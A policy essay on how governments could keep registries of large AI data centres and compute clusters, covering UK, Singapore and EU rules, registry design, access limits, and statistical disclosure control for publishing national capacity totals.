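Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but the designation did not create a duty to report. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper last updated in March 2026, acknowledges that data centres have no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience. Operators must still deal with planning and environmental authorities, whose files are largely public.

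The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. It would make Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for data centres whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. By 24 November 2026, the bill had reached the stage where the House of Commons considers the House of Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Once the bill became law, the data centre rules would still need further regulations to take effect.

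An operator would have three months from designation to give Ofcom its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives. Ofcom needs these company details to send legal documents, so the first list might not include the data centres' locations. Ofcom could get the locations by requesting them, inspecting sites or interviewing staff, and ministers could later add fields to the list. This order suits a cautious regulator, because Ofcom would start with the least sensitive information and collect more only when it had a use for it.

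The 1-megawatt threshold is very low for AI. On the assumptions used earlier for an invented site, that much power runs about 700 H100s, compared with roughly 101,000 at Biden's interim threshold. Ofcom's list would mix a few very large sites with many ordinary ones, and if it did not record capacity, a thief would have to work out which sites were large. A narrow register of frontier clusters lacks this protection because every entry is important.

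Officials can also reveal which sites are on a closed register by publishing its threshold. Singapore passed a law in October 2026 under which about two-thirds of its 70 data centres will need licences. The authorities did not name the companies, but The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as operators that meet the size threshold. Britain's largest future sites will be even easier to find, because the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas able to support data centres of more than 500 megawatts (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, House of Commons Library, 2026).

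The regulations that the Bill amends already let regulators share information with one another, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the police when this is necessary and proportionate. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government wants to limit sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain therefore could not use this channel to exchange declarations with China, the rival that matters most in arguments about an AI race.

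Services that the intelligence agencies provide, or that handle secret and top secret government data, would be exempt from all the duties. This keeps the most sensitive tenants out of Ofcom's files, but it also leaves Ofcom unable to say whether its list is complete.

### A layered design

None of these registers was designed for frontier clusters, but a custodian could combine their better features with lessons from the lists that leaked. The measures below are in the order they would apply to an entry, from the operator's declaration to the entry's deletion.

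The custodian should first write down the decisions that the registry has to support, then collect only the fields needed for those decisions. To find out who could train a frontier model, the custodian needs the operator, tenant, location and total capacity, but not the names of engineers, the layout of halls or the route of a power cable. This addresses the failure of the chemical security programme, whose system had accumulated plans and personal details for more than sixteen years.

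Addresses and security data should be kept in separate systems run by different offices, and tenants' names could go in a third file. Each entry would have a random code, and only a small office would hold the table that connects the codes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two files has a 2 per cent chance of being breached in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that both files are breached is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. The chance that at least one is breached is almost 4 per cent, nearly double the chance for a single file, but a list of security plans is harder to use without addresses, as is a list of tenants without buildings. The benefit disappears if one administrator's password opens both systems.

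Letting officials read only the entries their work requires limits what an insider can leak. Suppose that 200 officials can each read all 40 entries in a registry, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking everything they can read. The chance that the whole registry leaks in a given year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. If ten officials can read everything and the other 190 can read two entries each, that chance falls to about 1 per cent, and the expected number of exposed entries falls from about seven a year to less than one. A leak of some kind is about as likely as before, but it would usually reveal only two sites.

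The table applies this rule to the people most likely to ask.

| Reader | Task | What the task requires | What it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Check one declaration | The full entry for that site, for the length of the inspection | Other sites; guard routines |
| Export-control official | Trace a shipment of chips | Operator, chip types and numbers | Security measures; power supply |
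| Police and fire services | Respond to an emergency | Address, a contact who answers at night, hazards, how to get in | Chip counts; tenants' names |
| Foreign treaty partner | Check that declared capacity is within a limit | Total capacity, and the address of any site it will inspect | Domestic tenants; security measures |
| Parliamentary committee | Check the custodian's work | Totals, late filings, breaches and refusals, with single entries in a closed session | A copy of the registry |

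Many officials need only the answer to a specific question about a site. A prosecutor might ask whether a company declared a site before a certain date, and the custodian could reply yes or no without sending the entry. If the energy regulator had answered power companies' questions about their own substations this way, fewer parts of its study would have circulated. But someone could combine many answers to reconstruct part of the register, as people who request records can when an agency confirms one building at a time. The custodian would have to require a case number, limit the number of questions and refuse searches by area.

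A log of every view helps detect people who read entries unrelated to their work. It would also help an honest custodian answer an accusation like Iran's against the IAEA, although it cannot prove that nobody photographed a screen or stole a backup. The log is sensitive because it shows which sites interest investigators, so an auditor outside the registry's staff should hold it.

Deleting declarations on a schedule addresses the problem of the old chemical files. It works well for tenants who have left, past training runs and superseded chip counts, but it cannot remove the address of a site that still operates. Investigators may also need old declarations if they later suspect an operator of lying. A custodian could delete a declaration and still allow for such checks by keeping a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full text that changes if anyone alters a word. The operator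 would keep the original, and in a dispute the custodian could compute the hash of that copy and see whether it matched. The text should include a long random number, because a thief could otherwise guess a short declaration and check the guess against the hash. The operator could refuse to produce the original, so the law would have to treat refusal as a breach.

Outsiders should test the whole route a registry travels, as well as the computers. The agencies that prepared the American nuclear declaration checked their own parts carefully, but the failure occurred as it passed from one office to the next. Testers could send a dummy registry through the same sequence of agencies, legislators and printers to see whether its warning label stays on. They could also try to obtain entries through an ordinary records request or a plausible telephone call. Britain's Bill gives Ofcom powers to inspect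 operators, but a registry's custodian needs inspection just as much.

Some keepers of secret records plant false entries in them, so that they can detect a theft when someone acts on those entries. This might work in a domestic registry, but in one shared under a treaty, a false entry would be a false declaration, and a rival that discovered it might suspect a hidden project.

### Compared with a classified registry

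A government could instead classify the whole registry. In the United States, classified files sit on separate networks without ordinary connections to the internet, so classification would have ruled out the emailed notices in the draft American rule. Officials must pass a background investigation before reading classified files, and people who leak them face heavier penalties. These measures protect substantially against hackers and careless mistakes.

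Under Executive Order 13526, reading a classified document requires a need to know as well as a clearance. Officials do not always enforce the need-to-know requirement. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified intelligence in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He had a clearance but no professional need to read what he took, and his superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence. In 2019 about 4.2 million Americans were eligible for access to classified information, so requiring only a clearance restricts access less than it might seem.

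If the entries were classified, state inspectors and open courts could make little use of them. A new federal inspector may wait months for a clearance, and most local police officers have none. After a theft, the custodian would have to warn operators whose managers also lacked clearances, which could add to the kind of delay that was the worst failing in the chemical case. A foreign partner would need an agreement on protecting secrets as well as one on AI.

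Classifying most entries would interfere with the registry's main uses to protect facts that are already partly public. Classification makes more sense for the analysis the government adds, such as a ranking of clusters by strategic importance or a map of their shared dependencies. Few people need those documents, and they would help a military planner more than the entries would. A custodian could therefore hold the declarations under a statute that limits access to people who need them, and classify the analysis.

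### What police and fire services need

Even the looser system could leave out first responders. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a 2026 Police1 opinion article by a writer with decades in policing and national security, argues that police may learn how important a data centre is only when they reach its gate. A company's own security plan may not cover how police would get in or who could make decisions at night. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, wants exercises that check whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m.

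A fire service needs to know about a data centre's fuel tanks and batteries whether or not the site runs AI. In the United States, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 already requires sites that store hazardous chemicals above set amounts to report them every year to state and local planners and to the fire department. Diesel and battery acid can qualify, so many data centres have to file. Residents can ask for the reports, but an operator can have a chemical's exact location within the site withheld.

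Police and fire services can get most of what they need from the operator and from existing reports. The registry would help by telling them that a site exists, if they did not already know. In Australia the department can pass protected information to ministers and agency heads who manage emergencies, but this does not ensure that it reaches the officers who respond at the site. A custodian should check that the local emergency service has a working contact for each site, and leave the detailed plan with those who would carry it out.

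### Who loses a check

Secrecy keeps information from people who pose no threat. Residents near a data centre may want to check what its owner told the county, as people in Memphis did with xAI's gas turbines. A confidential registry would leave the permits public, but operators might argue that any information also held in the registry had become secret. The law that creates the registry should rule out that argument, as the American critical infrastructure law does for information that agencies obtain independently.

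Such disputes are becoming more common. Clark and colleagues report that the British government published a Data Centre Covenant in October 2026 amid growing local opposition. The covenant is voluntary, and developers who meet its "strict tests" on matters such as the environment and skills can get quicker grid connections. People who live near a site would have good reason to check whether its developer deserved the quicker connection.

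Journalists and legislators also lose a check on the custodian. The Australian guide's rules would exclude a reporter who wants to write about how the government uses its powers under the Act, so the same rule that hides a company's weaknesses would hide an official's mistake. It took a public audit to explain how the American nuclear list leaked. The custodian of a secret registry could have a similar accident, tell only the operators and face no questions.

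Published totals can restore some of this oversight. The custodian could also publish the number of inspections, late declarations, unauthorised views and refused requests without identifying any site. An independent auditor with full access could report whether the entries were accurate and whether officials had broken the access rules. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but that requires less trust than relying on the custodian to judge its own work.

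Operators and officials both have an interest in extending secrecy too far. Police1 warns against treating residents' lawful opposition to a data centre as a security threat. This matters for access logs, because a custodian that records who asks about a site could end up with a list of the site's critics. Logs of officials' access and records of the public's questions should therefore serve different purposes, and the custodian should delete the records of questions quickly.

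### The chemical reading rooms

The United States tried a compromise between publication and secrecy at the end of the 1990s. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must file accident plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plans include a worst-case estimate of how far a toxic cloud could spread and how many people live within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans online. Security officials objected that anyone in the world could then search for the plants where an attack would endanger the most people.

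Congress responded in 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. It suspended the public's right to request the scenarios and ordered the government to compare the added danger of posting them online with the safety benefits of disclosure. The Justice Department concluded in April 2000 that online posting would increase the risk of attack, while the EPA expected disclosure to encourage companies to prevent accidents. The government thus carried out something close to a formal test of added risk before deciding what to release.

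The rules that followed in August 2000 required at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors who show official photo identification and sign in may read the accident scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, and for plants that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take notes but may not copy or remove the documents. The rules also provided for a system that tells people whether an accident might reach a given address, without disclosing the plan.

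There is little evidence of how well this has worked. The government does not seem to publish regular counts of visits, so outsiders cannot tell whether few people want the information or whether the journey and identity check put them off. No attack on a plant is publicly known to have relied on the reading rooms, but that is weak evidence, as it was for registers of data centres.

The monthly limit also protects a long list much better than a short one. About 15,000 plants had filed plans when the rooms opened, so one visitor reading ten a month would have needed 125 years to see them all. One visitor could read a compute registry of 40 sites in four months, and four people working together could read it in a day. Answering questions about particular addresses would be no safer if the answers were exact. Someone who could ask whether a chosen point was within five kilometres of a registered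 site could find the edges of the five-kilometre circle around the site, and then its centre, in about 30 questions.

The local rule fits a compute registry better. A resident could see the operator's name, the declared power capacity and the result of the last inspection for sites near his home or workplace. He could compare the capacity with what the operator told the county, which a permit alone would not let him do. The custodian would still withhold tenants, chip counts and security measures. In Loudoun County, however, the local rule could open dozens of entries to one reader, so protection there would depend almost entirely on which fields the custodian left out.

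## Publishing national totals without exposing single sites

A custodian that keeps every entry secret can still publish totals. National computing power, counted in H100-equivalents, would show how fast capacity is growing. Total electrical power would help people judge how the industry affects the grid and their bills. The number of sites would show how concentrated the industry is. Compliance rates, such as the share of operators that filed on time, would show whether the custodian enforces its rules. An agency that collects under a strict statistical law, as the US Energy Information Administration could, may publish little else about its respondents.

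Totals are safest when many respondents contribute similar amounts. Frontier clusters are few and differ greatly in size, so one site can make up most of a regional total, which then reveals roughly how large that site is. Statistical offices met the same problem long ago with mines and factories, and addressed it with disclosure control, rules that stop published totals from revealing a single respondent's figures.

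### When a total gives away a site

Two rules are standard:

- Dominance rule: withhold a total if the largest n respondents supply more than k per cent of it.
- p% rule: withhold a total if the second-largest respondent could use it to estimate the largest respondent's figure to within p per cent.

The p% rule guards against a competitor, because a competitor already knows one of the figures in the total exactly. If T is the total and x1 and x2 are the two largest figures, the custodian withholds T when:

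T − x2 − x1 < (p ÷ 100) × x1

Suppose that a region has four sites of 900, 300, 60 and 40 megawatts (MW), each run by a different company. The figures in this example and the worked examples below are invented. The total is 1,300 MW, and the two largest sites supply 92 per cent of it. Under a dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 85, the custodian withholds the total.

The p% rule gives the same result. The company with the 300 MW site subtracts its own figure from the total and learns that the largest site has at most 1,000 MW. That is 11 per cent above the true figure of 900 MW, so the total fails the rule at p = 15.

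The two rules can give different results. If two sites had 450 MW each and the rest had 100 MW between them, the top two would supply 90 per cent, and the dominance rule would block the total. The p% rule would allow publication, because each large operator could learn only that the other had at most 550 MW, which is 22 per cent too high. With these settings, any total that the dominance rule allows also passes the p% rule. If the top two supply no more than 85 per cent of the total, the others supply at least 15 per cent of it, which is more than 15 per cent of the largest site.

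A dominance rule that looked only at the largest respondent would be much weaker. With sites of 500, 480 and 20 MW, the largest has only half of the total, yet the operator of the 480 MW site could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest site to within 4 per cent.

The custodian must apply both rules to companies, not buildings. If the company with the 300 MW site in the first example also owned the two small sites, it could subtract its own 400 MW from the 1,300 MW total and get exactly 900 MW.

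It also helps to keep p secret. Suppose the custodian used only the p% rule and the two small sites had 120 and 80 MW, so that the total was 1,400 MW and passed the rule. The operator of the 300 MW site would learn that the largest site has at most 1,100 MW. If it knew that p was 15, it could work out that the small sites together have at least 15 per cent of the largest site's capacity, since the custodian would otherwise have withheld the total. The largest site could therefore have at most 1,100 ÷ 1.15, or 957 MW, which is only 6 per cent above its true capacity of 900 MW. Many statistical offices refuse to reveal their value of p for this reason.

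### Getting a withheld total back

Withholding one number is seldom enough to keep it secret. If the custodian withholds the region's total of 1,300 MW but publishes the national total of 4,000 MW and the other two regions' totals of 1,500 MW and 1,200 MW, anyone can recover the withheld figure by subtraction.

The custodian therefore has to withhold a second regional total. If it withholds the 1,200 MW total, a reader learns only that the two missing regions add up to 2,500 MW. The second total must be large enough to hide the first. If it were only 50 MW, the sum would be 1,350 MW, which would nearly reveal the first region's 1,300 MW.

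Subtracting one period's total from the next can also expose a site. If the national total rises from 4,000 to 4,600 MW in a quarter when only one large site opened, that site has about 600 MW. Both totals might pass the dominance rule and the p% rule, because those rules test each total separately. Annual totals are safer than quarterly ones because several sites are likely to open in the same year.

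Compliance rates can also expose single sites. If the custodian announces that no site in a region passed inspection, the public learns the result for every site there.

### What outside estimates add

Statistical offices usually worry about competitors who can subtract their own figures from a published total. A compute registry also has to account for trackers such as Epoch AI, which can estimate everyone's figures from cooling equipment and permits, usually to within a factor of 1.4.

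Suppose a tracker's estimates for the four sites are centred on the true values and are never off by more than a factor of 1.4. The tracker would put the largest site between 643 and 1,260 MW, and the other three between 286 and 560 MW together. If the custodian then publishes the total of 1,300 MW, the tracker can subtract its range for the other three and place the largest site between 740 and 1,014 MW. The published total narrows the range from 617 MW to 274 MW, even though the tracker has no inside knowledge. The range narrows because a 40 per cent error on the smaller sites is fewer megawatts than the same error on the largest one.

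Outside estimates also make withholding a second regional total less protective. If permits place the second missing region between 1,100 and 1,300 MW, the first must have between 1,200 and 1,400. The operator of the 300 MW site could then infer that its rival has at most 1,100 MW, which is 22 per cent above the true figure. But if permits fixed the second region to within 20 MW, that ceiling would fall to 1,020 MW, and the first region would fail the p% rule at p = 15. The custodian should choose a second region whose sites are hard to estimate from public information.

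Neither rule addresses the risk of publishing the number of sites. Disclosure control normally assumes that the respondents' identities are known and hides only what they reported. For a few frontier clusters, however, their existence may be secret. If trackers have found 38 clusters above the threshold and the custodian announces that there are 40, a foreign intelligence service learns that it has two more to find. If the custodian announces 38, an enemy planner learns that the public list is probably complete. Rounding the count to the nearest ten would hide the difference, and errors in the trackers' lists would obscure it further.

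### What each remedy costs the reader

The table shows some common remedies applied to the region with 1,300 MW. The third column gives the most that the operator of the 300 MW site could infer about the largest site, whose true capacity is 900 MW.

| Remedy | What the public sees | Inferred ceiling for the largest site | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 MW | 1,000 MW | Nothing |
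| Rounding to the nearest 100 | 1,300 MW | 1,050 MW | Small changes |
| Rounding to the nearest 500 | 1,500 MW | 1,450 MW | Accuracy of up to 250 MW |
| Band | 1,000 to 2,000 MW | 1,700 MW | Growth within the band |
| Merging with the 1,200 MW region | 2,500 MW for both | 2,200 MW | The local figure |
| Random noise of up to 15 per cent | 1,430 MW, for example | About 1,380 MW | Certainty about any one region |
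| Delay of two years | The total from two years ago | 1,000 MW at that time | Current information |

Rounding to the nearest 100 narrowly satisfies the p% rule at p = 15, because the ceiling of 1,050 is 17 per cent too high. It adds little protection beyond that, since the rival's best guess is still about 1,000. Coarser rounding protects much better, but a country with a few thousand megawatts could then add a large cluster without changing the published figure.

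A band has the same drawback, and a move from one band to another also reveals the approximate total. A region that moves from the 1,000–2,000 MW band into the next one has probably just passed 2,000 MW.

Delaying publication protects figures that go out of date. Operators replace chips every few years, so an old chip count is of limited use to a competitor. A building's power supply changes more slowly, so a two-year-old figure may still be right.

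Merging regional figures is worst for residents and local grid planners, because they care about one place. Planners could still get the figure for their region through need-to-know access, but residents could not.

Random noise works well for totals that cover many sites. If a custodian distorts the figures of 40 equal sites by about 12 per cent each, in random directions, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by only about 2 per cent. In a region with one dominant site, the errors cancel much less, so the published total is roughly as wrong as that site's figure. The custodian must also keep each site's distortion the same from one release to the next, or readers could average many releases and recover the true figures. Differential privacy, a stricter mathematical standard, requires enough noise to hide whether any one site is in the data at all. If one site accounts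 for 900 MW of a 1,300 MW total, the noise would have to be on the scale of 900 MW, which would make the published total useless.

For a country with only a few frontier clusters, the simplest choice is probably to publish a single national figure each year, coarsely rounded and with no regional breakdown. The public can then see how fast the industry is growing, while outsiders have few numbers to subtract from one another to isolate a single site.

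### The European data-centre database

The European Union already publishes such totals to support energy policy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. They give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date, and how much backup its power and cooling systems have. They also report installed power, floor area, energy and water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic.

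This covers much of what a compute registry would collect, but not tenants or AI chips. The figure for server capacity is based on performance test results that operators may look up by the model of a server's ordinary processor, so it is probably a poor measure of capacity for AI training. The Commission can read every entry, while each national government can read only those for sites on its own territory.

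The Commission publishes the number of data centres that reported, their distribution by size, and their total installed power, energy use and water use, for each country and for the whole EU. It also publishes average efficiency. The largest size category starts at 10 MW and has no upper limit. On the assumptions used earlier, 10 MW would run about 7,000 H100s, and a cluster at Biden's interim threshold would need about 140 MW. A 12 MW data centre and a 900 MW one therefore fall in the same category. This protects the largest sites, but the public cannot tell from the size distribution which countries have a frontier cluster.

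To avoid identifying single sites, the Commission may publish the average efficiency for a type or size of data centre in a country only if at least three data centres fall into that category. The four-site region above would pass this test, although it fails both the dominance rule and the p% rule. The averages are weighted by energy use, so the region's average would mostly reflect its largest site, which would carry about 69 per cent of the weight if energy use were proportional to power.

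The minimum does not apply to national totals. If only one data centre in a country reported, the country's total would be that site's own figure. If two reported, each operator could calculate the other's figure exactly. Withholding that country's total would not be enough, because a reader could subtract the other 26 countries' totals from the EU total.

Low compliance has given the sites some accidental protection. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that only about 770 data centres, or 36 per cent of those eligible, had reported, and that the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data accurate and reliable. A company that subtracts its own figure from a national total cannot be sure that the remainder includes its largest competitor. Readers also cannot use such a total to measure growth, since it could double just because more operators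 reported. A custodian should print the compliance rate beside every total.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep information on individual data centres confidential. It classes all this information as affecting the commercial interests of owners and operators. It does not mention sabotage or espionage.

Schmidt and Joyner, of the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced the clause to lobbying. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. *Copy, paste, govern*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the use of algorithms, makes the same comparison and also finds a match in the regulation's preamble.

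The European Commission's December 2023 draft already provided for publication in totals (European Commission, 2023), so the lobbyists did not invent it. The new article added a ground for refusing freedom-of-information requests for a single site's figures. An official told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission had analysed many comments and adopted a text that reflected them. The Commission also maintains that confidentiality was always part of its proposal. This is true of the published figures but does not explain the ban on answering requests.

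Ten legal scholars told the two journalists that the clause could break EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam thinks authorities should decide case by case what deserves commercial protection. Her objection is persuasive because the clause covers everything an operator reports, including facts that the operator may advertise. Commercial confidentiality is also a weak ground for the clause, because the EU directive on environmental information does not let authorities use it to refuse requests about emissions, although they can refuse on public security grounds. A custodian with a real security reason for withholding a particular field would do better to cite that reason.

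According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission fears that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's data. Reporting has been low so far even with site data kept confidential, although it might have been lower otherwise. Once enough operators report, comparing countries that publish more with those that publish less would be a better test of whether confidentiality increases reporting.

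The directive behind the scheme also requires national governments to make operators publish environmental information, except trade secrets, but few operators do. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say* describes an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, another journalism group, which found that 44 of the Netherlands' 186 large data centres had published their electricity use and 47 their water use. When the group sought the same information across all 27 member states, many authorities refused because they considered it confidential or did not have it. Lighthouse Reports has since filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention.

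### The labels proposed in 2026

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission kept it but made an exception. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, published on 21 September 2026, would give each reporting data centre a public label similar to those on refrigerators.

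The label grades a site from A to G on energy efficiency and water efficiency. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that the database would issue the first labels by 15 August 2027 and other information about individual sites would stay confidential. The grades do not measure scale. A 900 MW campus with an A uses far more electricity than a 2 MW building with a G, so critics want the totals for each site.

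The March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) put the data centre's name, operator, region, size category and opening month on the label, but not its megawatts. According to Mondaq, the main change in the final text concerned nuclear energy, so the final label probably has the same fields. Anyone could then use the labels to list Europe's reporting data centres above 10 MW and their operators. Like the American reporting bill, the labels would therefore reduce the risk that a confidential registry adds.

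Publishing a ratio can also reveal a quantity. The water grade compares the fresh water a site takes in with the energy its computers use. A site graded C uses between 0.2 and 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the local water company's records show that the site took 200 million litres in a year, its computers used between 500 million and 1 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 57 to 114 MW. An exact ratio would have revealed the exact figure, so the letter grades act as bands. The energy grade reveals less, but a tracker could use it to replace an assumption about how much power the site uses beyond its computers.

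Another March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), exempts data centres that exclusively serve a country's defence or civil protection from reporting. As long as most operators fail to report, a missing label reveals little. If nearly all of them complied, a large, well-known data centre without a label would look like a military one. The Commission could avoid this by letting a few ordinary sites go without labels too, though that would make the scheme somewhat less credible.

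The argument has continued in the European Parliament, where the Spanish Socialist Nicolás González Casares called on 10 November for consumption figures for every site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. iEnergeia reports that four Greek members have asked the Commission whether it will publish each site's power, energy and water use and protect only what is truly sensitive. Their approach would suit a compute registry better than a blanket rule, since a custodian could publish the power of a well-known site and still withhold its tenants' names.

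Parliament and the national governments had two months from September to object to the regulation, but could not amend it. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, urged citizens to ask for an objection because of the regulation's confidentiality clause. A successful objection could have worked against the campaign's aim, because the 2024 clause has no exception for labels and would have stayed in force until the Commission produced another text.
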